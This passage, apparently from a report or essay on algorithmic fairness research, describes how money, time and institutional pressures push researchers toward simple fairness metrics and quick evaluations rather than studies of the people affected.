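A fairness metric fits easily into a research project because a student can calculate it on an existing dataset, journal reviewers will recognise it and a company can add it to its software. Studying the people a system affects requires new skills, new partners and more time, and projects typically last three to five years. One researcher who wanted to test how users saw a system asked his colleagues to stand in for them. Another sent PhD students without formal training to partner organisations for "short ethnographic studies" that lasted several days.

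Money also limited the remedies. One of the scientists was developing a fair credit-scoring model with a bank. In theory, they could have built separate models to predict default within six months, within a year and so on, and let each user choose, but the bank couldn't afford to build and maintain them all. Another scientist described an insurer that was interested in fairness techniques mostly because it expected a law to require them. Research groups also had to find work for the staff they already employed, which is roughly how a dentist's availability shaped the Chilean dataset.

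Not everyone saw this as a failure. One professor thought computer scientists should concentrate on distortions in the data and leave political questions to others. That view has some merit, because a modest correction that a company uses will do more good than an ambitious one that is never adopted. These were also academics looking back on their own work. Companies have more money and tighter launch dates, so different things may be feasible for them.

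The same pressures probably explain why so many evaluations measure awareness. Researchers can do that in a two-hour conversation with three developers, using a room and a recorder. A test that assigned 20 teams to each of two practices and had each team build a model for three months would take ten years of team time. The company would also have to let outsiders measure the results.
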